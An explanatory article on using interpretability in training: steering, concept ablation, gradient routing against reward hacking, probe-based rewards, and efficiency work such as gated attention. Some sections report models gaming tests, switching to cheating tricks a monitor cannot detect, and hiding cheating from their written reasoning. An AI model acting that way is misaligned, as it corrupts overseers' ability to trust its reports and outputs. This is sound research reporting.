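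In preventative steering, developers add this vector while they fine-tune the model and remove it afterwards. It may seem odd to push a model towards malice in order to prevent malice, but simple arithmetic shows why it can work. Suppose the model starts at 0 along the malice direction, and fitting the data requires a position of 3:

| Added during training | Shift the weights must learn | Position once the vector is gone |
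|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| +3 | 0 | 0 |
| −3 | 6 | 6 |

With +3 added, the activation is already at the value that fits the data, so the weights don't need to change. Steering away from malice, as in the last row, makes the weights compensate, and the finished model is worse than it would have been without steering.

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, observed the problem in the last row. They fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on bad medical advice while steering them away from a misaligned persona. The share of misaligned answers rose from about 19 to 28 per cent in the larger model and from about 24 to 50 per cent in the smaller one. Steering with random vectors did not cause a rise.

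A prompt can have much the same effect as the vector. In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction to the training examples that asks for the bad behaviour, and leave it out when people use the model. Because the instruction already prompts the behaviour, training does less to make the model behave that way in general. In one of Drake and Eberstadt's experiments with insecure code, inoculation lowered misalignment from 4.75 per cent to zero. Preventative steering, like ordinary steering, therefore has a simple black-box alternative.

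### Deleting a concept during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Helena Casademunt and others introduced in 2025, deletes directions from the activations instead of the gradient. Researchers fine-tune a model and compare it with the original to find the directions that represent unwanted concepts. Then they fine-tune the original model again, projecting those directions out of its activations at every step. The model can't use a deleted direction, so strengthening it no longer lowers the loss.

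In the pirate example, this would remove a but leave b, so the method depends on finding every direction that could have the same effect. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Casademunt and others cut misalignment by a factor of about ten. However, their method requires a complete misaligned training run before the real one.

Nadaf found a way to avoid the first run. He ran Qwen2.5-14B on the same answers twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. Because the answers were identical, the difference in activations had to come from the description. The differences had similar directions across four unrelated subjects, and Nadaf extracted these directions before any harmful fine-tuning.

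When he deleted these directions during fine-tuning on bad advice, misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero. Deleting random directions left the rate at 27.5 per cent. When he instead deleted the directions from the weight gradient, the rate was 26.6 per cent, compared with 26.7 per cent without the deletion. We would expect this from Goodfire's warning, but the two experiments trained different sets of weights, so they are not strictly comparable.

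But the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was supposed to learn, and its score on that task fell from 0.90 to 0. Nadaf points out that this was almost inevitable, because he measured the task and the side effect with the same rating of harmfulness. The experiment therefore can't show whether the method could remove a side effect while preserving the intended task. He also didn't test the model's general abilities, so the deletion may have damaged its capacity to represent characters of any kind.

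### A separate place for cheating

The methods described so far require finding an unwanted concept inside the model. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method that lets developers choose in advance where the model will store it. They reserve some weights for the unwanted behaviour, send the updates from bad examples to those weights, and delete the reserved weights after training.

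Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, adapted the idea to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating. Developers often have a monitor that catches some of the cheating. If they subtract points whenever it does, the model may learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses. Ward and colleagues' method, GRAFT, adds two sets of neurons to every MLP, called the retain adapter and the forget adapter. Training then goes as follows:

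1. The model attempts a task with both adapters switched on, and receives its usual reward even if the monitor flags the answer.
2. If the monitor does not flag the answer, training updates both adapters.
3. If it does, training updates only the forget adapter, and twice as strongly.
4. Alongside this, the model practises with only the retain adapter switched on, usually on tasks where it cannot cheat.
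5. At the end, the developers delete the forget adapter.

In this form of GRAFT, the monitor never changes the reward, so the model gains nothing by hiding from it.

In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B had to combine given numbers to reach a target, for example making 22 from 3, 5 and 7. It returned a solution and a program to test it, and was rewarded if the solution passed. It could cheat by returning a test that accepts everything, by removing the rule that each number may be used only once, or by substituting an easier problem. The monitor could detect only the first of these methods.

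Without intervention, the model learned to use that trick in most of its answers. With a penalty, it gave up the trick but removed the rule in about 26 per cent of answers. A developer who relied on the monitor would have thought the model was honest. With GRAFT, the model cheated in up to 38 per cent of answers while both adapters were on, and almost never after the team deleted the forget adapter. Its success rate on a version of the task that doesn't allow cheating was about 16 percentage points above the starting model's. The routing matters, because the final model still cheated about 22 per cent of the time when the team ignored the monitor and updated both adapters on every answer.

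Preventative steering and inoculation prompting reduced cheating in this experiment but did not eliminate it. In a variant where only half of the prompts allowed cheating, inoculation prompting did as well as GRAFT.

Surprisingly, deleting the forget adapter also prevents cheating that the monitor can't detect. In the number game, this is probably because the model never started using the other tricks, since the first one already earned reward. Elsewhere the model did use undetectable tricks throughout training, so something else must have helped. The forget adapter may have made all cheating likely, leaving little for the retain adapter to learn, as in preventative steering. Or it may have absorbed most of the updates because it already had the relevant features. Ward and colleagues consider their evidence for both explanations limited.

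They also fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on records of other models' coding work. Half of the records contained cheating, and only a fifth of those were labelled. When a prompt told the fine-tuned model to cheat on 99 new tasks, it never did. The model before fine-tuning cheated on about 30 per cent of them, as did a model trained on perfectly filtered data. But developers may not want an assistant that ignores such an instruction. Without the prompt, most methods gave cheating rates below about 5 per cent, and each method had only one training run, which is too few to rank them.

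GRAFT often leaves a model somewhat worse at the intended task than a penalty does. Useful skills can end up in the forget adapter and be lost when it is removed. If the model cheats every time, it produces no honest answers for the retain adapter to learn from. Ward and colleagues also chose tasks where penalties were known to fail and did not measure how common such tasks are.

GRAFT gives developers control over what the finished model has learned, but it barely depends on interpretability. Nobody had to find a feature or read an activation, because the developers chose where to put the cheating and the monitor looked only at the model's output. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle in pretraining, to keep dangerous knowledge in modules that developers can switch off for some users. If this works, it avoids the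 problem Shone and Dunlap found with unlearning, where most methods seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

### Rewards from a model's own activations

Goodfire's main demonstration does depend on reading activations. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to reduce hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as facts. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, and checking each claim with a strong model and a web search is expensive. A language model's activations often contain information about whether a claim is doubtful, even when the model writes it anyway. The method, reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR), uses probes to turn this information into a reward.

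They worked with Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google with 12 billion weights, and about 20,000 questions on subjects such as biology, law and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model, found the factual claims in Gemma's answers and checked them with web searches. The team used the results as labels to train probes on the activations of the original Gemma. These probes are more complex than the linear ones described earlier because they combine information from many tokens.

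The system runs in five steps:

1. One probe finds the passages in an answer that make a factual claim.
2. A second probe estimates the probability that each claim is false.
3. If the probability is high, the model has to reconsider the claim in a separate conversation. It can maintain the claim, retract it or correct it.
4. A third probe scores retractions and a fourth scores corrections. During training, both read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the text.
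5. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more probable.

The full reward is the probe's score multiplied by the frozen Gemma's written ratings of legibility and relevance. Retracting a claim is easier than correcting it, so the team also adjusted the reward to keep about 60 corrections for every 40 retractions.

After 360 training steps, the complete system produced 58 per cent fewer hallucinations than the original model. When it responds to a doubtful claim, it writes 32 versions and keeps one that the probes score highly. The reduction has three parts. Suppose the original Gemma makes 100 false claims:

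| Stage | Reduction | False claims left |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | – | 100 |
| Trained model by itself | 10 | 90 |
| Corrections placed in the answer as the model writes it | 35 | 55 |
| False claims that the corrections resolve, on balance | 13 | 42 |

The 35 points in the middle come from the effect of corrections on the rest of the answer. After its mistakes are corrected in the text, the model makes fewer mistakes in the sentences that follow. This is in-context learning, and it stops if the probes no longer flag doubtful claims.

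The 58 per cent figure therefore describes the model with probes attached, not what the model has learned. Someone who downloaded the trained weights and used them without the probes would get the 10 per cent. Even that is a side effect, because the training rewarded good responses to doubtful claims, not more accurate first drafts.

Still, the training contributed more than 10 points, because it also taught the model to write better corrections. A fairer comparison is with the original Gemma, using the same monitoring probes and placing its corrections in the text. That system reduced hallucinations by roughly 31 per cent without reinforcement learning. The training thus seems to account for a little under half of the total reduction, though some of the difference may come from choosing among 32 versions.

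The improvement didn't come from saying less. On its own, the trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, and Gemini preferred its answers to the original model's 50.9 per cent of the time. Most benchmark scores hardly changed, though MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2. Gemini counted the hallucinations with the same tools it had used to label the probes' training data, so if it systematically misjudges some kind of claim, the probes will have learned the mistake and the evaluation will not reveal it. Prasad and colleagues checked many of the labels by hand to reduce this risk.

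Computing the rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,818, roughly a ninetieth of the $344,064 that the team estimates Gemini with web search would have cost. The method still needs an expensive judge, because Gemini had to label the examples that the probes learned from.

Prompting Gemma to rate the responses would have taken even fewer resources, so the team compared the probes with Gemma's written ratings from 1 to 10. Each method had to pick the best of 256 responses to a false claim. The probes' choices resolved the claim nearly 15 percentage points more often. Prasad and colleagues conclude that Gemma's activations contain a better ranking than Gemma can produce in writing. That may well be right, but only the probes were trained on Gemini's labels. Fine-tuning Gemma on the same labels to give written ratings would have made the comparison stricter.

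### Does training on a signal spoil it?

Many researchers object to using such probes in training at all. A probe that detects false claims is a useful check on a finished model. But if the model has been trained to score well on the probe, a good score may only mean that the model has learned to pass it while still making false claims. In the pirate example, the labelled feature stayed at zero while the pirate speech came back through another direction. In experiments, models have also learned to evade monitors that read their internal activations.

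Google reported a related problem in October 2026. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for cheating was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, signs of cheating in the solutions became 26 per cent more common, while words about cheating in the reasoning became 61 per cent less common. The share of cheating cases in which the model did not mention the cheating rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

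Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought it was becoming more honest. In a similar run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change. The model still mentioned most of its cheating, so the signal was less reliable but still had some use. This result concerns written reasoning, and a probe that reads activations might hold up better or worse. But the problem resembles the one in Ward and colleagues' number game, where a penalty removed only the cheating that the monitor could detect.

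Goodfire first replies that the details of the method matter, and that running the probe on a frozen copy of the model avoids the worst of the problem. If the probe reads the activations of the model in training, the model can raise its score either by writing something better or by changing its activations while writing the same thing. A frozen copy receives only the text, so changing the activations doesn't raise the score. In the hallucination study, the reward probes also worked about as well on the trained model's activations as on the frozen copy's, which suggests that the model had not learned to disguise its activations. Goodfire adds that the method has kept working over billions of tokens of training.

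This is good evidence, but the frozen copy blocks only one of the two routes. The model could still learn to write false corrections that the probe on the original Gemma scores as true. A frozen probe is in effect a reward model, and models have often learned to exploit reward models. The legibility and relevance ratings make the probe harder to exploit. Prasad and colleagues say that the intended behaviour was easier for the model to learn than fooling the probe, and that more training might change this.

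Researchers can find out whether a hallucination probe still works after they use it as a reward, because they can check for hallucinations without the probe. For example, a web search can establish when García Márquez published a novel. Nobody has an equivalent test for whether a model is being deceptive, so a developer who used a deception probe as a reward would have a hard time finding out that it had stopped working.

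Goodfire's second reply is to train with one set of tools and test with another. Tools used in training have to use little compute, so they might be SAEs or transcoders. Developers need to test a finished model only once, so they can use slower methods such as activation oracles. The proposal is sensible but works only if the two sets of tools fail in different ways. Goodfire concedes that the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how networks represent things. If training pushed a behaviour into a form that doesn't fit this assumption, both sets could miss it. Goodfire is more hopeful about activation oracles because they can learn to read a wider range of representations.

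Another answer, from GRAFT, is to keep the monitor out of the reward and use its signal to choose which weights learn from an example. The model then gets no extra reward for evading the monitor. Ward and colleagues tested a compromise in six small environments, applying the monitor's penalty only when the model practised with the retain adapter alone, which was a minority of its attempts. In one environment, the model answered questions such as "What color is a banana?" and earned extra reward for adding a word like "actually" or "indeed". The monitor recognised "actually" but not "indeed", so when the penalty applied to every attempt, the model switched to "indeed". With GRAFT and both adapters on, it did not learn to avoid the words that the monitor could detect. Across the six environments, deleting the forget adapter removed more of the cheating than any other method did. Nobody has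 yet reported the same test with a probe on activations as the monitor.

Goodfire describes all its solutions to the problem as hypothetical and says they would need extensive testing before anyone used them to train a leading model. In *Don't Fight Backprop*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with two Goodfire leaders, the host reports that they consider the techniques immature and think developers probably shouldn't use them on such models today.

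## Does understanding the mechanisms make training more efficient?

Goodfire hopes that interpretability will make training more efficient as well as easier to control. In *On Optimism for Interpretability*, it compares the field to the microscope, which mattered most for the new methods it led to, and expects similar benefits for training and efficiency, but gives no measurements. In the hallucination study, using probes to compute the rewards made scoring the answers much cheaper, but did not reduce the cost of learning from them.

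"More efficient" can mean that a model learns from fewer examples, that it reaches the same loss with less compute, or that fewer training runs fail. One kind of saving does not guarantee another. For example, if a large model has to read 200,000 examples to find the best 100, developers save training data but may not save compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) measures savings in compute by the compute-equivalent gain, which is the compute an old method needs to reach some level of performance divided by the compute a new method needs to reach the same level. A method that halves the compute has a gain of 2.

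### The training data behind a circuit

Induction heads, which copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the current word, are a natural test case, because researchers know what they do and roughly when they form. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, asked which training texts produce them. They give each training example z the score

I(z) = −∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇f

where f measures how well a head does its job, for instance how much attention it gives to the token it should copy. The vector ∇f shows how f changes with each of the head's weights, and ∇L(z) shows the same for the loss on z. The matrix H corrects for how sharply the loss curves in different directions. The calculation ignores all weights outside the head.

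Suppose a head has only two weights and H makes no difference. If ∇f = (3, 1) and ∇L(z) = (−2, 1), the score is −(−6 + 1) = 5. Gradient descent on z moves the weights in the direction (2, −1), which raises f, so training on z helps build the head. A training example with ∇L(z) = (1, 0) scores −3 and hinders this.

Chen and colleagues scored every example from the period in which the heads form, in four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million weights. Many of the top examples were repetitive, such as XML, LaTeX, database rows and a meaningless string that repeats "Aczg". They then retrained the models with up to 10 per cent of the examples removed or repeated. Removing high-scoring examples delayed the heads and repeating them made the heads form sooner, while the same changes with random examples had no such effect. In-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to predict later text,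 rose and fell with the heads, which supports the old hypothesis that induction heads contribute to it.

But all the runs ended with similar head scores. The heads kept developing even when the team ignored 95 per cent of the examples in the critical period. The same heads evidently form from ordinary text, only a little later.

In a further experiment, a language model described the patterns in the top examples and wrote programs to generate more text of the same kind. Adding this text raised the head scores at the end of the period by 10 to 16 per cent in all four models. Patterns from the 14-million-weight model helped the largest model more than its own patterns did (a rise of 9.8 per cent, compared with 2.6). A tiny model could therefore select examples for a large one.

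None of this reduced the compute needed to train the model. With the added text, the curves for general language modelling and factual knowledge closely followed those of ordinary training. Chen and colleagues present this as good news because the extra text did no harm. But if the loss falls at the same rate, the model needs as many steps as before to reach any given loss, and calculating the influence scores takes additional compute.

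This may be because the heads form early in training. In one of the experiments they were forming at around step 1,400, and a full Pythia run has 143,000 steps. Having the heads from the start could therefore hardly save more than the first 1 per cent of the run.

### More induction heads, but not a better model

A fair test of the claim has to hold compute constant. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, did this with models of 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion weights. They mixed the ordinary training text with snippets that exercise the induction mechanism directly, each a sequence of 20 random tokens followed by an exact copy. A snippet preceded half of the ordinary texts at the start of training, and this share fell steadily to zero by the end. Models of the same size received the same number of updates, so the snippets replaced some ordinary text.

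The snippets increased induction-head activity, most clearly in the two smaller models, but did not consistently improve performance on tasks where the model learns from a few examples in its prompt. Scores on 14 standard benchmarks hardly differed. Among the 1-billion-weight models, the one trained only on ordinary text clearly did best on 19 simple tasks, such as finding the next item in a series.

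The snippets also made the models worse at predicting ordinary text. Researchers usually measure prediction with perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. A model with a perplexity of 15 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely tokens.

| Training text | 0.13 billion weights | 0.5 billion | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text only | 21.8 | 16.0 | 14.1 |
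| With repeated snippets | 25.8 | 17.9 | 14.9 |

Sabry and Belz then disabled the strongest 2 per cent of induction heads in each layer. This lowered the smallest model's score on the simple tasks by 22.6 per cent after ordinary training, but by only 4.9 per cent after training with the snippets. They interpret this to mean that the snippets create spare induction heads that the model doesn't depend on. Measuring only the heads' activity would have made the method look successful.

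The experiment doesn't rule out that better-designed data would help. Random tokens are a poor substitute for ordinary text, and some of the damage may have come from displacing it. Chen and colleagues repeated examples from the real training data, and their models did not get worse.

### A head start that fades

Researchers can also put a circuit directly into the weights instead of using data to teach it. Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Reset*, came to this through a puzzle about pre-pretraining, a short phase of training on one kind of text before the main training on another. They trained a model of 127 million weights on up to 100 million words, then replaced its vocabulary and everything tied to it with random values. They kept the rest of the network and trained the model again on new English text. After 10 million words, a model first trained on English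 had a perplexity 45 per cent lower than that of a model with a random start. Earlier training on German or Turkish lowered it by 35 and 37 per cent, so most of the benefit didn't depend on the earlier text being in English.

The head start came mainly from an induction circuit. When Fittschen and colleagues copied only the first layer, two heads that attend to the previous token, and four induction heads into a randomly initialised network, it achieved 79 per cent of the full gain after 30 million words. With six random heads instead, it achieved 37 per cent. When they erased the circuit from the pretrained network, only 6 per cent of the gain remained.

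They then built the circuit by hand, using a few statistics from the trained network but none of its weights. After another 30 million words, the results were:

| Starting point | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Random weights | 88.4 |
| Network pretrained on 100 million words | 70.9 |
| Random weights plus the hand-built circuit | 70.5 |

This is the clearest case so far in which knowing a mechanism made learning faster. It is also an unusually strict test of the explanation, because a circuit built from a wrong one would probably not have worked.

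But the advantage shrank once the randomly started model had formed its own induction heads, after 15 to 30 million words. By 300 million words, the network pretrained on English was only about 1 per cent ahead, which is within the noise. That is about 420 million tokens, and developers now train even small models on trillions. The hand-built circuit could still be useful for a language with very little written text. Fittschen and colleagues tested the circuit at only one amount of training, so nobody knows exactly how quickly its benefit fades.

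Pre-pretraining on sequences of matching brackets did better in the long run. At 300 million words, the network trained this way was still 3 per cent ahead of the one with a random start. It had formed no induction heads during pre-pretraining, and the study does not explain its advantage. Other researchers had reported in 2025 that such sequences let a model with a billion weights reach its usual loss with a third fewer tokens. According to Fittschen and colleagues, a later replication did not find this gain consistently across model sizes and languages, and another study found no benefit over using the same compute to train on ordinary text.

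### Choosing examples by their features

Fine-tuning uses far less data than pretraining, so the choice of examples may matter more. Several groups have used SAEs to choose them. In *Diversity-driven Data Selection for Language Model Tuning through Sparse Autoencoder*, Yang, Nie and colleagues (2025) go through the examples from the longest instruction to the shortest and keep each one that activates a latent that no example already kept activates. They aim for a small set with as many different features as possible.

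The team at Meta fine-tuned Llama-2-13B on selections from two standard collections of instructions and answers, then tested whether it followed precise instructions, such as using a keyword three times. After training on 1,000 selected examples from the Alpaca collection, the model followed every instruction in 26.8 per cent of prompts. It scored 19 to 22 per cent when the examples were chosen by three rival methods, which selected for varied topics, dissimilar texts or long answers, and 36.2 per cent when trained on all 52,000 examples. On the other collection, training on 3,000 selected examples worked almost as well as training on all 70,000 (34.8 per cent against 35.5).

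But a much simpler rule sometimes worked as well. Selecting the 3,000 Alpaca examples with the longest instructions gave 30.3 per cent, slightly more than the 29.8 per cent for the SAE method. The number of active latents in a text correlated strongly with its length (r = 0.92), so a method that favours texts with many active latents will tend to pick long ones.

The SAE was trained on 10 billion tokens of text, whereas the whole Alpaca collection, at no more than 1,024 tokens per example, has at most about 53 million. Training an SAE on that much text makes sense only if many later projects use it.

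Swift and Psounis (2026), in *Follow the Features*, use a ready-made SAE for Gemma 3 12B and also take into account how strongly each latent responds. They rank latent j by

importance = μⱼ ‖wⱼ‖ / Hⱼ

where μⱼ is its average activation over the dataset, ‖wⱼ‖ the length of its decoder vector, and Hⱼ the entropy of its non-zero activations, which is high if the strength varies a lot. They then choose the 100 examples that most strongly activate the top latents. To keep long texts from having an advantage, they fixed the length at 256 tokens.

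They compared the method with random choice and with two methods that use no interpretability. GRAPE prefers examples close to what the model would already write, and S2L looks at how a smaller model's loss on each example changes during training. The "wins" in the table are the percentage of answers that a judge model preferred to a reference answer, and the other figures are average benchmark scores:

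| Training examples | Llama 3.1 8B: wins | Llama: benchmarks | Qwen 3 8B: wins | Qwen: benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 at random | 0.00 | 24.13 | 12.00 | 40.80 |
| 100 from GRAPE | 0.28 | 23.85 | 15.60 | 41.10 |
| 100 from S2L | 0.55 | 23.99 | 14.77 | 41.07 |
| 100 from SAE features | 0.95 | 23.70 | 13.66 | 41.17 |
| Full dataset | 0.31 | 26.85 | 12.16 | 42.58 |

Swift and Psounis say that no method wins decisively, which seems right. With Llama, the SAE method had the most wins, but 0.95 per cent of the 300 test questions is about three answers, and the SAE method's benchmark score was slightly below that of random examples. With Qwen, both rival methods had more wins than it did. Full training kept the best benchmark scores with both models.

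The method also ranked the same four latents highest in two quite different datasets, so they may reflect something common to all instruction data, or a quirk of the SAE, rather than what is most worth learning from either dataset. Selecting 100 examples requires running Gemma on tens of thousands, which takes far more compute than training on the 100. As with Meta's SAE, the method would save compute only if developers reused the result for several models.

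Other researchers use SAE features to write new examples instead of selecting existing ones. *Less is Enough* (2026) includes a proof that an SAE measures feature coverage exactly, while methods based on clusters of similar texts only approximate it. This follows from defining coverage by the SAE's own activations. Experiments are needed to determine whether a model learns more from data that cover those features.

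### Attention sinks and the gate that removes them

The best candidate for saving compute is a change to the attention mechanism. In many transformers, attention heads give much of their attention to a token that carries almost no information, typically the first one in the text. Researchers call such a token an attention sink.

The usual explanation is that softmax forces a head's attention to add up to one, so the head has to attend to something even when nothing in the text is relevant. It sends its attention to a token whose value vector is close to zero, which adds almost nothing to the residual stream. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this the no-op theory in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies.

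A head needs extreme numbers to do nothing in this way. Suppose it puts 99 per cent of its attention on the first of 1,000 tokens, and the other 999 have equal scores. The first token's score must then exceed each of the others by ln(99 × 999), or about 11.5. The activations that produce such scores can be hundreds of times larger than normal, and they make a network harder to train and run with low-precision numbers.

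Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, gave each head a direct way to stay silent. The team, which makes Alibaba's Qwen models, multiplies the head's output Y by a gate:

Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(XW)

Here X is the rescaled residual stream at the current position, W is a matrix of trained weights, σ maps each number into the range from 0 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. If a head's output is (4, −2) and its gate is (0.05, 0.9), the result is (0.2, −1.8). A gate value near zero suppresses the matching entry of the output, whichever positions the head attended to.

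They tested the gate in a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion weights, of which about 2.5 billion are active for any token. After 400 billion tokens of training, the model with the gate had a perplexity of 5.761, compared with 6.026 without it, and scored 60.8 rather than 58.8 on MMLU, the test of general knowledge. The average share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7 to 4.8 per cent. The gate slowed the model by less than 2 per cent. Extra experts added twice as many weights as the gate but lowered perplexity only to 5.964.

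So the gated model reached a lower loss for almost the same compute, which means a compute-equivalent gain above 1. These comparisons don't show how large the gain was, because that would require finding the point at which the gated model matched the ordinary model's final loss. The gain also varied, and in a model with 1.7 billion weights and 28 layers, trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, the gate lowered perplexity only from 6.180 to 6.130.

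The gate also made training more stable. Training can fail if the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, is too high. In a deeper version of the same model, trained on a trillion tokens, ordinary attention reached a perplexity of 7.363 at a learning rate of 0.0053 and broke down at 0.008. With the gate, perplexity fell to 7.101 at the lower rate and 7.078 at the higher one. Most of the improvement came from the gate itself, and very little from the higher learning rate it allowed.

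### Did the diagnosis come before the design?

Qiu and colleagues on the Qwen team chose their gate by experiment rather than deducing it from a theory of attention sinks. Gates have been common in neural networks since the 1990s, and the team had noticed that an existing design with gates kept much of its benefit after they removed the part that was supposed to provide it. They then compared more than 30 variants, which differed in where the gate went, how it worked and whether the attention heads shared it. After that, they tried to explain why the best one worked.

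That explanation has two parts. First, a head multiplies by its value matrix and then by its output matrix, with nothing non-linear in between, so the two amount to one rather limited matrix. A gate between them removes the limit. Second, the best gates are close to zero most of the time, which filters out information that is irrelevant at the current position. Several variants test these ideas:

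| Variant | Perplexity | Attention on the first token (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 6.026 | 46.7 |
| Separate gate for each entry of a head's output | 5.761 | 4.8 |
| One gate value for each head | 5.792 | 7.3 |
| Same gate for all heads | 5.801 | 30.1 |
| Gate on the values, before attention mixes them | 5.820 | 29.7 |
| Gate that cannot fall below 0.5 | 5.900 | 45.1 |
| Gate that ignores the input | 5.917 | 36.4 |

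The gate that can't close still gives nearly half of the improvement in perplexity, so filtering explains only part of it. Removing the sinks seems to matter even less for perplexity. When all heads share a gate, the first token still gets 30 per cent of the attention, yet the model has 85 per cent of the full improvement. Removing sinks may matter more for long texts. When the team extended the models to 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 on a test of long contexts and the ordinary one scored 31.7.

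In an earlier study, however, the diagnosis came first. According to Su and colleagues, *Quantizable Transformers* proposed the no-op theory in 2023 after finding that some heads in BERT put most of their attention on tokens with tiny value vectors. The paper added gates to attention to remove the extreme activations, which made models hard to compress. Qiu and colleagues call this the work closest to their own. Understanding the mechanism thus led to a gate that was meant to make compression easier, and two years later a large search showed which gate to use and that it also lowers the loss.

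Su and colleagues describe the same order in the field as a whole. Researchers first exploited sinks, then studied their causes, and since 2025 have concentrated on removing them. Other remedies follow from the theory. One changes softmax so that a head's attention weights can add up to less than one, which cut the first token's share of attention from 65 to 3.3 per cent. The theory still doesn't explain how sinks develop during training or why the value vectors shrink.

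Developers also can't simply delete the cause of the sinks from a finished model. Removing 3 of the 6,144 experts in one Qwen model eliminated the sinks, but the model then produced repetitive, uninformative text. A network trained with sinks comes to depend on them, so the time to intervene is before training. Shen and Shen (2026) report in *Gated Sparse Attention* that Qwen did this by adopting the gate in Qwen3-Next, and that the paper on the gate won a best paper award at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference.

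### Architectures built for recall

Induction heads had already influenced the design of new architectures. In standard attention, doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation, so researchers have long looked for substitutes that need less. Many of these did worse than transformers at predicting text, and researchers used small artificial tasks to help explain why. In one such task, associative recall, a model reads pairs such as "a 4, b 2, c 7" and then has to answer "2" when it sees "b" again, which is what an induction head does.

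The H3 paper (2022) found that existing substitutes for attention were poor at recalling earlier tokens and comparing them with the current one, and introduced a layer built to do both. Similar tasks guided the design of Hyena (2023). The *Zoology* study (2023) traced most of the remaining performance gap between attention and one family of substitutes to associative recall in real text.

In this line of work, knowledge of a mechanism guided the design. Researchers used it to work out what a layer that needs less compute had to be able to do, and to devise a test that takes minutes instead of a full training run. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (Singh, 2026) still counts the ability to form induction heads among its criteria for comparing attention mechanisms. But this knowledge was rather abstract, since the designers had to know that recall matters and roughly how attention achieves it, not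 which heads do it in any particular model. They also still had to try many layers.

### Why training runs blow up

A failed training run can waste a lot of compute, and in one case a detailed diagnosis of the failure led directly to a fix. Developers save memory and time by storing numbers in BF16, a format that keeps only two or three significant digits. For more than two years, people who trained GPT-2 in BF16 with flash attention, a fast way of computing attention, had reported that the loss could suddenly explode after several thousand steps. They could avoid this by using higher precision or ordinary attention, but both are slower.

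In *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, Qiu and Yao (2025) replayed a failing run with the same data in the same order and changed one thing at a time. The run still failed when only the second layer used flash attention, and replacing flash attention in that layer alone prevented the failure. Computing the output of six of that layer's twelve heads in higher precision also prevented it.

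The cause was a bias in the rounding. A thousand rounding errors of size 0.001 typically add up to about 0.03 if their signs are random, but to 1 if they are all positive. In the failing run, the errors tended to have the same sign and pushed the weights in similar directions at different tokens and steps, so they accumulated until training broke down. Qiu and Yao made a small change to flash attention that reduces the bias, and the run remained stable.

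They describe earlier remedies, including the Qwen gate, as ad hoc patches, but the gate may help for a related reason. It reduced the largest activations in the 15-billion-weight model from about 1,053 to 94, and Qiu and colleagues suggest that smaller activations make BF16 errors less harmful.

*Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention* (2026) traces a different failure, which develops late in training, to the backward calculation in a newer version of flash attention. The proposed fix matches the accuracy of 32-bit attention but uses 4.7 per cent more compute, so it saves compute overall only if failures would otherwise waste more than that. The developers of the Kimi K3 model use a related remedy, keeping the attention output in 32-bit precision. Early warnings of failure could also save compute. *Spectral Alignment as Predictor of Loss Explosion in Neural Network Training* (2025) proposes a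 measure of the network's internal state to provide them, and Qiu and Yao used it to recognise failing set-ups quickly.

Whether this counts as interpretability depends partly on how the term is defined. Qiu and Yao explain the arithmetic of training rather than what the model has learned, and they did not need to label any features. But they traced the fault to particular layers and heads by intervening on them, much as researchers do with activation patching.

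### Where past gains came from

Many engineers would say that efficiency comes from trial and error, scaling laws (formulas that predict a model's loss from its size, data and compute) and better engineering. The historical record mostly supports this view. A 2024 estimate put the total gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023 at about 22,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues removed inventions from a small transformer one at a time to try to find out which ones produced this gain.

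Most of the inventions tested, such as better activation functions and normalisation, improved training efficiency by less than a factor of 2. Together they improved it by less than a factor of 10. Their gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from replacing LSTMs (an older kind of network) with transformers, predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but the measured improvement was 7.9-fold.

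The team estimates that the improvements it could reconstruct had made training 3,360 times more efficient by 2023. Most of this gain came from two changes whose effects grow with scale. Switching from LSTMs to transformers contributed a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and amount of data, known as Chinchilla scaling, contributed a factor of 3.7. Because gains multiply, their shares are compared on a logarithmic scale: log(352 × 3.7) / log(3,360) is about 0.88, or 88 per cent.

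Neither change came from looking inside a trained language model. The transformer's inventors were trying to improve machine translation, and the Chinchilla team trained hundreds of models of different sizes and fitted curves to the results.

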